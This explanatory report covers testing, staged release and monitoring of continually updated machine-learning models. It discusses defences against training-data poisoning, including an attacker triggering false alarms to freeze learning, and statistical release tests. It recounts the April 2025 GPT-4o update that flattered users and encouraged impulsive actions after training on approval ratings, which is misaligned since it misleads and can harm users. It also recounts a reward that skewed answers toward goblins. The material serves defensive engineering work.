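| Ignore inputs with uncertain predictions | 35.9% | 46.2% |
| Also train on altered copies of each image | 20.1% | 24.0% |
| Also average the model over time | 19.8% | 20.2% |

Ignoring uncertain predictions did little against the attack that produced confident errors. Park and colleagues found the same weakness in their tests, where predictions for malicious images tended to be confident. Malicious images made up 20% of each batch at the start and still made up at least 15% after two such filters had removed suspicious images. Training on altered copies helped far more but required extra computation for each input. Averaging over time slows every change to the model, including useful ones.

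Robust averages can also make a model less accurate when there is no attack. Using medians raised the error rate from 14.9% to 15.2% on the small photographs and from 66.6% to 69.6% on a harder set. A less visible drawback is that the median limits the influence of any minority, honest or not. If a new scanner supplies 20% of a hospital's images, the method will be slow to adjust to them for the same reason that it resists an attacker with 20%.

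An operator can also reduce the attacker's share of the training data by limiting how much each account contributes. Suppose 10,000 customers send 90 records each and one attacker sends 100,000 from a single account, which is 10% of the total. If training uses at most 100 records from any account, the attacker's share falls to about 0.01%. The attacker would need about 1,000 accounts to get back to 10%, so the limit's effectiveness depends on how well the operator checks who can open one. The limit also gives less weight to large honest customers, whose data may be the most informative.

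Learning only from trusted sources, such as cases that a fraud investigator has confirmed, gives stronger protection because an attacker then has to deceive the investigator as well as the model. But confirmed cases are fewer, arrive later and cover only the transactions that somebody chose to investigate, so the model may be slow to detect new kinds of fraud.

Holding data back before training gives the operator time to inspect them. Kloft and Laskov suggest storing new data until there are enough to estimate the false-alarm rate with confidence, for example after 24 hours, and only then training the detector on them. The delay does the most harm where conditions change fast, and it protects the model only if the inspection can detect the attack.

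An attacker who cannot move the detector far enough to get an attack through might still exploit the limit on false alarms by provoking enough of them to switch off the detector's learning. The detector would then be a fixed model, and drift would gradually make it less accurate, which some attackers might want.

Finally, the operator can keep a frozen copy of the validated model and limit how far the model that keeps learning can move from it. As with the FDA's comparison against the original device, small changes then cannot add up to a large one. In the web experiment, the typical attack closest to the boundary was 0.058 radii away. Limiting the average to 0.05 radii from its starting point would have blocked a typical attack of every kind tested. It would also have kept the detector from following any larger real change in traffic. To allow more movement safely, the operator would need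 trusted examples that show whether the traffic has really changed.

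## How much testing does each update need?

An update can make a model worse even if nobody has tampered with its training data, so developers usually test each new version before releasing it. The number of test cases they need depends on how small a fault they have to rule out, and the total workload depends on how often they release.

### The arithmetic of a release test

Suppose a new version handles all $n$ test cases without a failure. If its true failure rate were $p$, the chance of this result would be $(1-p)^n$. Setting that chance to 5% gives an upper bound on the failure rate with 95% confidence:

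$$p = 1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

With 300 independent cases, the bound is about 1%. If the cases are instead ten readings from each of 30 patients, and a fault affects all of a patient's readings, the test contains only 30 independent cases and the bound rises to nearly 10%.

Most models already make some errors, so developers also need to know whether the new version makes more of them than the old one. They can run both on the same cases. Let $q$ be the share of cases that one version gets right and the other gets wrong, and let $m$ be the largest acceptable loss of accuracy. If the two versions are in fact equally accurate, the number of cases needed to rule out a loss of $m$ is about

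$$n=\frac{(1.645+0.842)^2\,q}{m^2}.$$

The 1.645 limits the chance of passing a version that is worse by $m$ to 5%, and the 0.842 gives an equally good version an 80% chance of passing. With $q=5\%$ and a margin of one percentage point, the test needs about 3,100 cases. Halving the margin raises this to about 12,400.

A smaller test rejects many harmless updates. With 1,000 cases, an equally good version would pass only 41% of the time. Developers can avoid these rejections by releasing every version unless the test shows a statistically significant loss, but they would then release 59% of versions that are one point worse. A report of "no significant regression" therefore means little unless it gives the number of test cases.

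### Weekly and five-hourly releases

If an expert needs five minutes to determine the correct answer for each case, 3,100 cases take about 258 hours. A weekly release would therefore need six or seven people working full time. A release every five hours, the length of Cursor's training cycle, would need about 104,000 new cases a week and more than 200 people. Software developers can automate much of this checking, but a hospital that records 20 relevant episodes a week would need three years to collect enough cases for one test.

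Frequent releases also give bad versions more chances to pass. Suppose one candidate in ten is one point worse than the current version, and 5% of those worse candidates pass the test. A bad version would then get through about once every four years with weekly releases, but about nine times a year with releases every five hours.

Developers can compensate by making each test stricter. To keep the chance of passing any such version in a year below 5%, even if every candidate were that bad, they would need about 7,800 cases per release if they release weekly, or 11,800 if they release every five hours. The stricter standard requires less than four times as many cases per test, so most of the extra work comes from repeating the test 34 times a week.

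### Labelling only the disagreements

If two versions of a model give the same answer to a case, they are either both right or both wrong, so labeling that case cannot affect the comparison. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (Balachandran, 2026) bases a release test on this fact. Both versions process the same live inputs, and people label only a sample of the cases on which the versions disagree.

For a model that gives yes-or-no answers, the two versions disagree on about 155 of the 3,100 cases in the example. Labelling only those takes 13 hours instead of 258, and releasing an update every five hours would take about 11 people instead of more than 200. In general, if the versions disagree on a share $\rho$ of cases, the number of labels needed falls by a factor of roughly $1/\rho$. Balachandran proves that no valid procedure can do better, apart from logarithmic factors.

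Some updates need no labels. An update can't reduce accuracy by more than the rate at which the old and new models disagree, so disagreement below 1% on unlabelled inputs rules out a one-point loss. Operators can also check the test's result continuously and stop as soon as they have enough evidence. In replayed data from 785 pairs of old and new models, 56% of harmless updates passed without labels. When labels were needed, the test used a median of 327, compared with 2,906 for labelling cases without regard to disagreement.

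The guarantee applies to answers that can be scored as right or wrong, and an extension covers some measures of calibration. It does not cover open-ended text that a person or another model has to judge. The method also does not make late labels arrive sooner.

### Rare and severe failures

A model that causes a severe failure once in 10,000 cases has a 97% chance of completing a 300-case test without a severe failure. Ruling out a failure rate of one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean cases, and ruling out one in a million takes about three million. A test run every week or every five hours is unlikely to include that many new cases.

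Testers can get more from each case by concentrating on dangerous situations. Suppose fog occurs in one landing in 1,000. If a landing system handles 300 independent foggy landings without a failure, its failure rate in fog is probably below 1%, so fog causes a failure in fewer than one in 100,000 landings. Testers would need 300,000 ordinary landings to support the same bound. However, they have to know that fog is dangerous, and their foggy cases have to resemble the real ones.

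Engineers can also use the old version's record. If it handled three million stored cases without a severe failure, they can run the new version on the same inputs and have experts review the cases where the two versions disagree. If they disagree on 0.1% of the inputs, any new failures on the stored cases must be among those 3,000. This comparison is useful only while the stored cases still represent current conditions, and it cannot reveal new failures on kinds of input that the records do not contain.

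### Reusing one test set

Developers often reduce labelling by testing every update on the same cases. Balachandran observes that such test sets are "exhausted by repeated use". Suppose a team has 20 candidates that are all exactly as accurate as the current version. On 5% of 1,000 test cases, each candidate is right where the current version is wrong, or the reverse. If the candidates' errors are independent, the highest-scoring one will beat the current version by about 1.3 points by chance. The team would release that candidate and record an improvement, although it is no more accurate than the current version.

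The problem grows when each round of development builds on the last, because the surviving version reflects many earlier choices made with the same cases. Usama and Qadir (2026) calculate a correction in *Where Did the Update Go?* With $K$ candidates in each round and the option of keeping the current version, up to $(K+1)^t$ sequences of decisions could have led to the versions under test in round $t$. Dividing the permitted chance of error by that number restores the guarantee.

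With four candidates a round, there are almost 9.8 million possible histories by the tenth update, so ruling out a 1% failure rate takes about 1,900 clean cases instead of 300. Ten separate tests would use 3,000, so careful reuse can still save work. But the correction assumes that developers never train on the test cases or use them to guide training, and the cases become outdated as conditions change.

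A related error comes from checking the results repeatedly as they arrive. Usama and Qadir simulated updates that were exactly at the limit and recomputed a standard 95% bound after every five cases. The procedure wrongly passed 33% of them instead of the intended 5%.

### Small losses that add up

Even with a perfect test, performance can decline slowly if each update is compared only with the previous one, as in the earlier example of ten updates that each lost one point. Statisticians call this "bio-creep", a term from drug trials in which each new drug only has to be almost as good as the last one approved.

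Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) simulated the problem for diagnostic software in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*. An update was acceptable if it improved sensitivity or specificity and reduced neither by more than five points. They compared rules for approving updates and ran each simulation 50 times.

In one simulation, each proposed update lowered one measure by 2.5 points and raised the other by 1.25, and the measure that fell alternated from one update to the next. Each update looked like a reasonable trade, but together they made both measures worse. In another simulation, the proposed updates improved for 15 rounds, then alternated between ten rounds of decline and ten of improvement. The table shows the average sensitivity of the last approved version.

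| Approval rule | Steady decline | Rise and fall |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the original | 78.8% | 69.7% |
| Compare with the latest version | 71.5% | 80.1% |
| Compare with the original | 77.9% | 74.9% |
| Compare with every approved version, with a limit on errors | 77.8% | 79.9% |

Feng and colleagues require each candidate to be acceptable compared with every version approved so far, because comparing it only with the latest version allowed bio-creep. Comparison with the original alone prevented bio-creep, but once updates had improved on the original, later ones could lose those gains and still be approved.

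Their stricter rule also limits the expected number of bad approvals. Each candidate's test uses part of a fixed error allowance, and that part becomes available again when the test leaves a moving window, set at 15 rounds in the simulations. Without the window, too little of the allowance would eventually remain to approve anything.

In a more permissive version of the rule, the limit on bad approvals rises in proportion to the number of proven improvements. Feng and colleagues count improvements instead of approvals because a manufacturer could otherwise inflate the count by switching back and forth between two equivalent models.

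When most updates were good, the strict rule delayed them while evidence accumulated, so patients would have had a worse model in the meantime than if every update had been approved. In a simulation where the developer kept retraining on more data, the strict rule eventually reached a sensitivity of 95.2%, almost the same as the 95.8% reached by approving everything. Averaged over the whole period, however, sensitivity was 82.5% under the strict rule and 92.2% when everything was approved. Both were much higher than the 57.4% from keeping the original model.

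The strict rule failed when the ranking of the models kept changing. In that simulation, every proposal was worse than the current version on average but temporarily looked better. The rule ended with a sensitivity of 63%, compared with 77% for the original model, although the difference averaged over time was only about two points. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) starts from the same weakness, which is that these error limits hold only if the data keep the same distribution. Drift therefore undermines the guarantee when developers most want to update.

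Feng and colleagues suggest combining automatic approvals with a thorough review by experts every couple of years. The experts could choose new reference versions and check whether the old comparisons still make sense.

### Regressions behind a steady average

Average accuracy can hide many regressions. Usama and Qadir trained a language model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 2,000 medical questions and then tested it on other subjects. Its accuracy on those subjects rose by 1.1 percentage points, but 7.7% of its answers changed between right and wrong. These figures imply that about 4.4% of answers went from wrong to right and 3.3% from right to wrong. Another 2.2% changed from one wrong answer to another.

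Counting regressions would reveal the 3.3%, but wouldn't show whether they were concentrated in one group. Developers can test groups separately, but ruling out a one-point loss in each of 20 groups takes 20 times as many cases, or about 62,000 in the earlier example. Limiting the chance of a mistake across all the groups together takes even more.

### Declaring where an update may act

Usama and Qadir propose checking where an update changed the model's decisions. Approval plans assume there is evidence that an update changed only what its developer declared, and this check could supply it. Their paper is a recent preprint, and most of its experiments use multiple-choice questions instead of a product's real traffic.

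Before training, the developer declares a region $E$ of inputs on which the model's decisions may change, such as medical questions. A written rule, a fixed language model acting as judge or a score with a fixed threshold decides whether an input belongs to the region. The developer publishes a digital fingerprint of this definition, so nobody can quietly redraw the region after seeing what changed. Leakage is the share of decisions outside the region that differ between the old version $f_0$ and the new version $f_1$:

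$$\lambda(E)=P\big(f_0(X)\neq f_1(X)\mid X\notin E\big).$$

The developer also has to report how much of the traffic the region covers, since a region that included everything would have no leakage.

Overall disagreement cannot replace this measure. One update in the study was supposed to change decisions in a region that covered 8.9% of inputs, and it changed 23.7% of the decisions there. Those changes alone made the two versions disagree on 2.1% of all inputs, so a test requiring less than 2% disagreement would have rejected the update even if there had been no leakage.

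### A test without labels

An operator can measure leakage by comparing the two versions' answers, without correct answers from experts. To show that leakage is below 5%, the operator can keep a running score that starts at 1. Each unchanged decision outside the region multiplies the score by $0.99/0.95\approx1.042$, and each changed decision multiplies it by $0.01/0.05=0.2$. The update passes if the score reaches 20.

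Reaching a score of 20 takes 73 cases if no decisions change. Each changed decision adds about 39 more unchanged cases. If the true leakage were 5% or more, the expected score would never rise above 1, so by Ville's inequality the score would have at most a one in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. The operator can therefore check the score after every case without weakening the guarantee.

The numbers 0.99 and 0.01 suit an update with about 1% leakage. Usama and Qadir's test averages scores designed for several levels of leakage, so the operator doesn't have to guess the level. To certify that leakage is below 2%, the test needs 172 unlabelled cases if nothing changes, close to the theoretical minimum of 149. If the update has 1% leakage, the test needs a median of about 1,070 cases. Usama and Qadir also provide a slower test that gives valid limits for every tolerance at once.

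### How far narrow updates spread

The main experiments used Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, with about 34,000 questions from eleven subject areas. Usama and Qadir gave each model medical training, legal training or a new company policy of filing science and technology news under business. They trained these updates as adapters and measured the changes on questions they had not used for training.

| Model and update | Changed decisions inside region | Leakage | Leakage with anchoring |
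|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, medical | 33.5% | 9.9% | 3.3% |
| Qwen, legal | 24.0% | 9.5% | 2.2% |
| Qwen, policy | 9.7% | 21.8% | 1.6% |
| Llama, medical | 25.2% | 15.9% | 5.2% |
| Llama, legal | 22.3% | 15.6% | 3.1% |
| Llama, policy | 7.6% | 30.5% | 2.7% |

Across repeated training runs, only about 7–36% of the changed decisions fell inside the declared region. Rounding in the computer's arithmetic causes some changes, but regrouping the unchanged model's inputs altered fewer than 1% of decisions. None of the ordinary adapter updates could be certified at 5% leakage.

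The policy update leaked so much partly because the models learned to favour the letter C. In the training questions, science and technology was always option D and business was always option C. More than 80% of the changed answers outside the news questions moved to C. Shuffling the options during training cut leakage to 7.9% for Qwen and 11.4% for Llama. A test limited to news questions would have missed the leakage, because the updated models classified the articles as intended.

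Describing an update's subject did not help predict which decisions it would change outside the declared region. A language model judged which inputs fell within the update's scope, and its judgements predicted those changes little better than chance. A trial run of the training, which took little compute, predicted them much better. But developers would still have had to declare 19–40% of all traffic to keep leakage below 5%, which would make the declaration much less informative.

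### Anchoring an update to the old model

Leakage closely followed how far the new model's answer probabilities had moved from the old model's on inputs outside the region. Usama and Qadir measured this movement with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. They prove that the decision on an input can change only if the divergence on that input is at least $g^2/2$, where $g$ is the difference in probability between the old model's two most probable answers.

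A divergence of 0.02 can be enough to change the answer when the probabilities are 60% and 40%, but it takes a divergence of at least 0.405 when they are 95% and 5%. Close decisions are therefore the easiest to change, which the experiments confirmed.

Anchoring penalises this movement during training. The developer runs the old model on unlabelled questions from a set $A$ and minimises

$$\mathcal L_{\text{task}}(\theta)+\beta\,\mathbb E_{x\sim A}\big[\mathrm{KL}(p_{f_0}(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,p_{f_\theta}(\cdot\mid x))\big].$$

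The first term trains the model on the new task, and the second keeps the new model's probabilities close to the old model's. A larger $\beta$ restrains the update more. The table gives results for $\beta=1$. With $\beta=10$, leakage from the medical update fell further, to 1.4% for Qwen and 2.5% for Llama.

For all six combinations of model and update, Usama and Qadir could certify an anchored version at 5% leakage after 200–1,750 unlabelled cases. The certificates held on questions they had kept aside until the end. More familiar remedies, such as replaying old examples or training more gently, either left too much leakage or removed much of the policy change.

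Anchoring reduced Qwen's gain on medical questions from 2.8 points to between 1.5 and 2.2. The anchor questions had to have the same format as the decisions that developers wanted to protect, and ordinary chat text barely helped. Most anchored updates to a third model, Mistral-7B, could not be certified. The method worked when developers retrained all of a model's weights in very small steps, and with several forms of reinforcement learning. However, the study did not cover reinforcement learning from real users over many turns, which is the kind Cursor uses.

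### What a leakage certificate leaves open

Leakage measures only where decisions changed, so an improvement outside the region counts against an update and a harmful change inside it does not. Operators still need labelled tests to find out whether the update works.

A low average can also hide severe changes in a model's responses to one kind of input. Usama and Qadir taught the models 400 deliberately false facts and used anchoring to limit the side effects. Qwen's overall leakage was 5.3%, but the update changed about 90% of its answers to closely related questions about other subjects. Operators should specify such kinds of input in advance and test each one separately.

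Small amounts of leakage can add up, just as small losses of accuracy can. After four ordinary updates, 19% of Qwen's decisions outside all the declared regions differed from the original model's. With anchoring, the figure was 4.3%. The general guarantee is the sum of the limits for each update, so at 5% each it reaches 100% after 20 updates and becomes meaningless. With a release every five hours, that would take just over four days. Comparing the current model directly with the original gives a tighter limit, but it requires another test.

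The method failed on open-ended chat. Another language model judged that grouping the inputs differently changed the substance of 21% of Qwen's responses and 11% of Llama's, even with no update to either model. Small rounding differences can alter an early word and then everything that follows. Anchored updates changed 23–40% of responses, and none could be certified even at 10% leakage. Developers of general chatbots would first need more repeatable outputs or a better way to decide when two long answers are equivalent.

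### Requiring an update to bring a gain

An update that passes every test for harm may still have no benefit. *SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for language models that choose between fixed options, such as the right department for a customer's message. The system accepts an update only if it brings a significant gain on 80 held-out cases from the new conditions and lowers accuracy on stored cases from earlier conditions by no more than five points.

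The test for a gain counts only the cases that exactly one version gets right. If the new version is right on nine of them and the old version on one, the gain is ten points. The chance of at least nine heads in ten fair coin tosses is about 1%, which is below the 10% threshold, so the update passes. If the split is six to two, the gain is still five points, but the chance of at least six heads in eight tosses is 14%, so the system rejects the update.

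In all three runs with the smaller of two Qwen3 models, the gain-based gate accepted three useful updates and rejected one that had no new conditions to learn. An earlier gate, which allowed learning only when the model seemed to have become worse, never allowed training on one of the new tasks because the model already handled it fairly well. Accuracy on that task ended at 78%, compared with 88% under the gain-based gate.

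The full system reached an average accuracy of 70.5%, against 66.3–68.1% for the alternatives. Most of the improvement came from replaying old examples and adjusting how strongly training kept the new model close to the previous one. Removing the gate lowered accuracy by only 1.2 points.

With a larger model, the gate rejected a useful update for classifying financial news on Twitter in all three repetitions. The update gained 2.5–7.5 points on the 80 test cases, which was too little for the test to confirm. The system ended at about 66% accuracy on that task, while methods without the gate reached 69–73%. Confirming a five-point gain with 80% power would take about 180 cases if one version was right and the other wrong on 10% of them. As models improve, the remaining gains get smaller, so a gate of this kind needs more data to detect them.

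Saeed and colleagues' gate allows each update to score up to five points lower than the current model on earlier conditions, so repeated updates could add up to a much larger loss. The system also tests a half-trained and a fully trained version at each stage. Each has a 10% chance of passing by luck, so up to one in five useless updates could show a false gain. Developers who release every five hours would need a stricter threshold and a fixed reference version.

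### When testing can keep pace

Before developers shorten the interval between releases, they should show that enough fresh cases and trustworthy labels arrive in that interval. If each update needs 155 labels and experts can provide 310 a week, developers can release at most two updates a week, and fewer if outcomes arrive late. Developers also need to set a limit on errors and losses for the whole sequence of updates, because amounts that are acceptable in each update can add up over a hundred of them.

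Developers should then show that the release test catches bad updates. The earlier example of a preapproved plan assumed a test that stops 90% of them. Developers can check such a figure by deliberately damaging copies of the model in different ways and running the test on them. If the test stops all 30 independently chosen faults, they can be 95% confident that it stops at least 90% of faults of those kinds. In Balachandran's experiments, the release test raised an alarm on planted regressions after a median of 964 cases.

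Planted faults reveal little about kinds of failure that nobody thought to plant, so severe failures need separate tests, built from known accidents and dangerous conditions. If the necessary test cases take a month to collect, developers can still train a copy every hour but should release a new version only once a month.

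## Can a bad update be caught and reversed in time?

An updated model that passes its release test may still have faults that the test was too small or too narrow to reveal. Operators therefore usually introduce the update in stages and keep the old version ready. This limits the damage only if faults show up while few people are exposed and if restoring the old version undoes most of the harm.

### One update, stage by stage

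Suppose a pharmacy chain has an assistant that answers a million customer questions a day. A new version has passed its release test, but in one answer out of 10,000 it recommends a dangerously high dose, which the old version never did.

During shadow running, customers see only the old version's answers, while engineers can find crashes, slow responses and kinds of question that the test set lacked. They could also find the dosing fault without exposing anyone to it, since one day produces about 100 wrong doses, but these are hard to recognise. If the two versions differ in substance on 2% of questions, the 100 wrong doses are among 20,000 disagreements. A pharmacist would have to read about 600 of these, chosen at random, to have a 95% chance of finding at least one wrong dose.

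Shadow running cannot show how people would respond to the new version's answers. A customer's second message replies to the old version's answer, so engineers never see how a conversation with the new version would have gone.

The chain then releases the new version for 1% of questions, or 10,000 a day. On average this produces one wrong dose a day, and the chance of seeing none on the first day is

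$$\left(1-\frac{1}{10{,}000}\right)^{10{,}000}\approx e^{-1}\approx 37\%.$$

A one-day trial will miss the fault more than a third of the time. A three-day trial will miss it about 5% of the time, provided somebody notices every wrong dose. If only one affected customer in ten reports the problem, the trial must last about 30 days to give the chain a 95% chance of hearing about it. The choice of customers also matters, because a trial among employees may include few elderly people who take several medicines.

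Many faults also occurred before the update, but less often. If the old version gave one wrong dose in 10,000 answers and the new one gives two, no single case shows that the update is to blame. The chain has to assign customers to the two versions at random and compare the rates. Even if it knows the old rate exactly, it needs about nine days at 1% of traffic for an 80% chance of detecting the increase. The comparison also covers only what the chain measures, and if it measures customer ratings, customers may rate a confident wrong answer highly.

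Wider release reveals faults that depend on heavy load or affect only small groups, and it reveals rare faults sooner. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one wrong dose, the chain needs enough answers to produce three on average. That takes three days at 1% of traffic and 43 minutes at full release. A small release limits the harm after someone notices the first case. If staff need another day to confirm the fault and restore the old version, about one more customer gets a wrong dose at 1% of traffic, compared with about 100 at full release.

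Rollback also gives some evidence about the cause of a fault. If the fault continues under the old version, the update probably did not cause it.

### OpenAI's flattering update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that had passed through most of these stages. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI first explained in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had relied too much on short-term feedback while trying to improve the model's default personality.

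OpenAI gave a fuller account on 2 May in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). It said the update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data, including an added reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

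As a hypothetical example, suppose the main signal scores an honest answer 0.2 points above a flattering one, while user approval scores the flattering answer 0.5 points higher. With 10% of the total weight on approval, the honest answer leads by 0.13 points. A change that raises this weight to 20% still leaves the honest answer ahead by 0.06, so engineers who tested each such change separately would find nothing wrong. Two of these changes together raise the weight to 30%, and the flattering answer then leads by 0.01.

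Before release, OpenAI's offline tests generally looked good, and the small group of users in its A/B test seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide whether to release the model measured sycophancy. The company gave the favourable results more weight than the testers' impressions and released the update.

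| Date in April 2025 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 | Began the release |
| Friday 25 | Completed it |
| Sunday 27 | Concluded that the behaviour was unacceptable and changed the model's standing instructions that night |
| Monday 28 | Began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours |

The old version of ChatGPT was back for everyone about four days after the update was fully released. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time. A longer trial with 1% of them might not have helped, because the A/B test relied partly on the same kind of rating that the update had been trained to improve.

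OpenAI afterwards changed its release rules so that problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality can block a launch even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests, give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some versions before release, and announce small updates along with their known limitations.

### CrowdStrike's faster route

A faulty configuration file, not a learned model, caused the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024. CrowdStrike makes Falcon, security software that runs on its customers' computers, and updates it by two routes. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company runs automated and manual tests on the software itself, including its machine-learning models, uses it internally and releases it to early adopters. Customers can also choose to stay one or two versions behind. Files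 with new rules for recognising attacks took a faster route, which had no staged release and gave customers no such choice.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the fault to a new type of rule. Its definition listed 21 inputs, but the software supplied only 20. All 12 automated test cases accepted any value for the 21st input, so the software never tried to read it. The first rules sent to customers, in March and April, also accepted any value for that input and worked normally.

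On 19 July, CrowdStrike released a rule that needed a specific value for the 21st input. An automatic validator approved the file because it was built on the assumption that the software would supply all 21 inputs. When the software tried to read the missing value, it crashed Windows.

CrowdStrike released the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27, 78 minutes later. By then it had affected 8.5 million Windows devices, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CrowdStrike Shares How a Rapid Response Content Update Caused Global Outage*. Withdrawing the file protected computers that had not yet received it, but did not repair those that had crashed. Ten days later, on 29 July, the company reported that about 99% of its Windows sensors were online again.

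The lesson about the release pipeline also applies to learned models, because operators have the same reason to rush updates. A bank that retrains its fraud model to keep up with criminals may be tempted to skip release stages, as CrowdStrike did with its rules. In both cases, past successful updates are weak evidence that the next one is safe, since they may never have used the faulty part of the system. Cloudflare's 2025 outage followed a similar course.

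Releasing the file to a small group of computers first would probably have caught the CrowdStrike fault before it spread, because affected computers crashed soon after loading the file. The company has since begun releasing files in stages, with a waiting period at each stage, and testing every new rule in the software that will read it. It also lets customers decide when and where to install the files. Staged release is less likely to catch a model that makes one bad decision in 10,000, because the first computers to receive it would appear to work normally.

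### Regressions in 2026

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-6 Luna, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT, to give shorter and less flattering answers. Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026) reports that in OpenAI's own tests it made more factual errors than the version of 7 October on all six measures. Its scores on the company's health tests, where higher is better, also fell:

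| Test | 7 October version | 29 October version |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, adjusted for length | 50.4 | 48.2 |
| HealthBench Hard | 27.2 | 22.8 |
| HealthBench Consensus | 95.0 | 93.3 |
| HealthBench Professional | 48.2 | 47.4 |
| MentalHealthBench | 51.73 | 48.68 |

The new version's mental-health score had a standard error of about 0.97 points. If the old version's score was about as precise, chance alone is unlikely to explain a three-point drop.

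OpenAI published these results on the day of the update, so it knew about the regressions when it released the model. The tradeoff may have been reasonable, since answers to the health questions became about 12% shorter and flattery can do harm too. But Infobae, citing the AI news site Mixed, reports that OpenAI gave no comparative results for the reduction in flattery, so outsiders cannot weigh the gain against the loss. The new version also made fewer factual errors than the August model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Whether a rule against increased factual errors would block a release therefore depends on which earlier version the company uses for comparison.

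Earlier in the year, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, complained that it had gotten worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the software and instructions around the model.

| Change | Released | Reversed or fixed | Days in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less reasoning by default | 4 March | 7 April | 34 |
| Bug that kept discarding earlier reasoning | 26 March | 10 April | 15 |
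| Instruction to write shorter answers | 16 April | 20 April | 4 |

Anthropic made the first change to reduce waiting times and reversed it after users objected. The bug went undetected through human and automated code reviews, several kinds of test, and use by the company's own staff. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, and two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce. The instruction to write less had passed several weeks of internal testing, but a broader set of tests, run with individual lines of the instructions removed, later showed a 3% drop in performance on one test.

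The three changes affected different users at different times, so their combined effect looked like a vague, inconsistent decline. Anthropic began investigating in early March but at first could not distinguish the reports from normal variation in feedback. By 16 April, a week before the company was ready to compensate subscribers, Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) had reported widespread complaints. If Anthropic had left a randomly chosen group of users on the February configuration, engineers would have had a stable baseline. Anthropic has since promised gradual releases, broader tests and longer observation periods for changes that might reduce the model's intelligence.

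The software that runs a model can make its responses worse even when the model's weights and instructions haven't changed. The programmer Simon Willison quotes a notice from Anthropic that a faulty rollout of this software lowered the quality of some Claude Opus 4.1 responses for 56.5 hours in August 2025. Operators therefore need to monitor the whole system and be able to restore all of it.

### Continuous monitoring

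Many operators have no plan for detecting a decline in performance. Dolin and colleagues cite a review that found only 9% of FDA-registered AI healthcare tools had a plan for surveillance after deployment. They criticise current checks as manual and sporadic, and want monitors with stated error rates.

Repeated checks cause false alarms after release, just as they can let bad updates pass before release. If a team tests a healthy model every day, and each test has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days is 79%. Staff may then start to ignore the alarms.

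A running score like the one in the leakage test lets the team check after every use. Suppose the old version fails once in 1,000 uses and the team wants to know whether the new one fails three times as often. The score starts at 1. Each failure multiplies it by $0.003/0.001=3$, and each success multiplies it by $0.997/0.999\approx0.998$. If the failure rate has not risen, the score has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. If the rate has tripled, the score usually reaches 20 after roughly 2,500 uses, or about six hours of a trial with 10,000 uses a day.

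This score suits a new release better than long-term monitoring. Ten days of normal results would push it so close to zero that a later fault would take more than a week to raise an alarm. A standard remedy, CUSUM, resets the score to 1 whenever it falls below 1. With these resets, a false alarm will eventually happen, so the operator chooses how often to accept one. If the alarm is set at a score of one million, a healthy model averages at least a million uses (100 days in this trial) between false alarms. A tripled failure rate would still raise an alarm in a little over a day.

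Operators usually monitor more than one measure. If 50 independent monitors each have a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 92%, so the operator has to control errors across the whole set. Dolin and colleagues recommend testing separately for a change in the data and for a loss of performance larger than an agreed limit. A change in patients' ages may do no harm, so staff should respond to an alarm about it by checking the model before they replace it. If performance has fallen, they should look for the affected groups and collect labels for them.

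All this assumes that staff recognise failures when they happen. If outcomes take 30 days to arrive, monitoring them cannot reveal a bad update any sooner. Suppose an update to a service with a million uses a day raises the failure rate from one in 1,000 to three in 1,000. A full release would cause about 60,000 extra failures before the first outcomes arrived, while a release to 1% of traffic would cause about 600. Slow outcomes are a reason to keep a release small for longer.

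Assigning cases to models at random can make partial labels useful sooner. If a bank randomly splits payments between its old and new fraud models, it can compare reports of missed fraud after one week, before most reports arrive. The comparison is fair if cardholders report both models' misses equally quickly, but it can mislead if the new model catches large frauds and misses small charges, which cardholders take longer to notice.

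Operators can also monitor signals that are available immediately, such as complaints, unusual inputs or disagreement between the new and old versions. These can give an early warning, but a fault that affects none of them will stay hidden until the outcomes are known.

### Where rollback fails

Restoring the old version cannot undo some of the harm a bad update has already caused. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes GPT-4o endorsing harmful statements after its April 2025 update. According to Infobae, one person wrote on Reddit that ChatGPT had supported their decision to stop taking a medicine. The rollback restored a more balanced chatbot, but it could not reverse any effect that decision had already had on the person's health.

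If a model learns every hour and engineers discover that it went wrong ten days ago, restoring the last good copy also removes ten days of useful learning. They can recover some of it by retraining on stored data, if they kept those data and can separate the good from the bad. If an assistant has memory, notes written by the faulty version remain in the store after its weights are replaced. The operator needs to know which version wrote each note and be able to remove those from the faulty period.

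A fault can also pass into later models through their training data. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how its models increasingly mentioned goblins and gremlins. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. The company later found that a reward meant for an optional "Nerdy" personality favoured answers that mentioned such creatures. That personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins.

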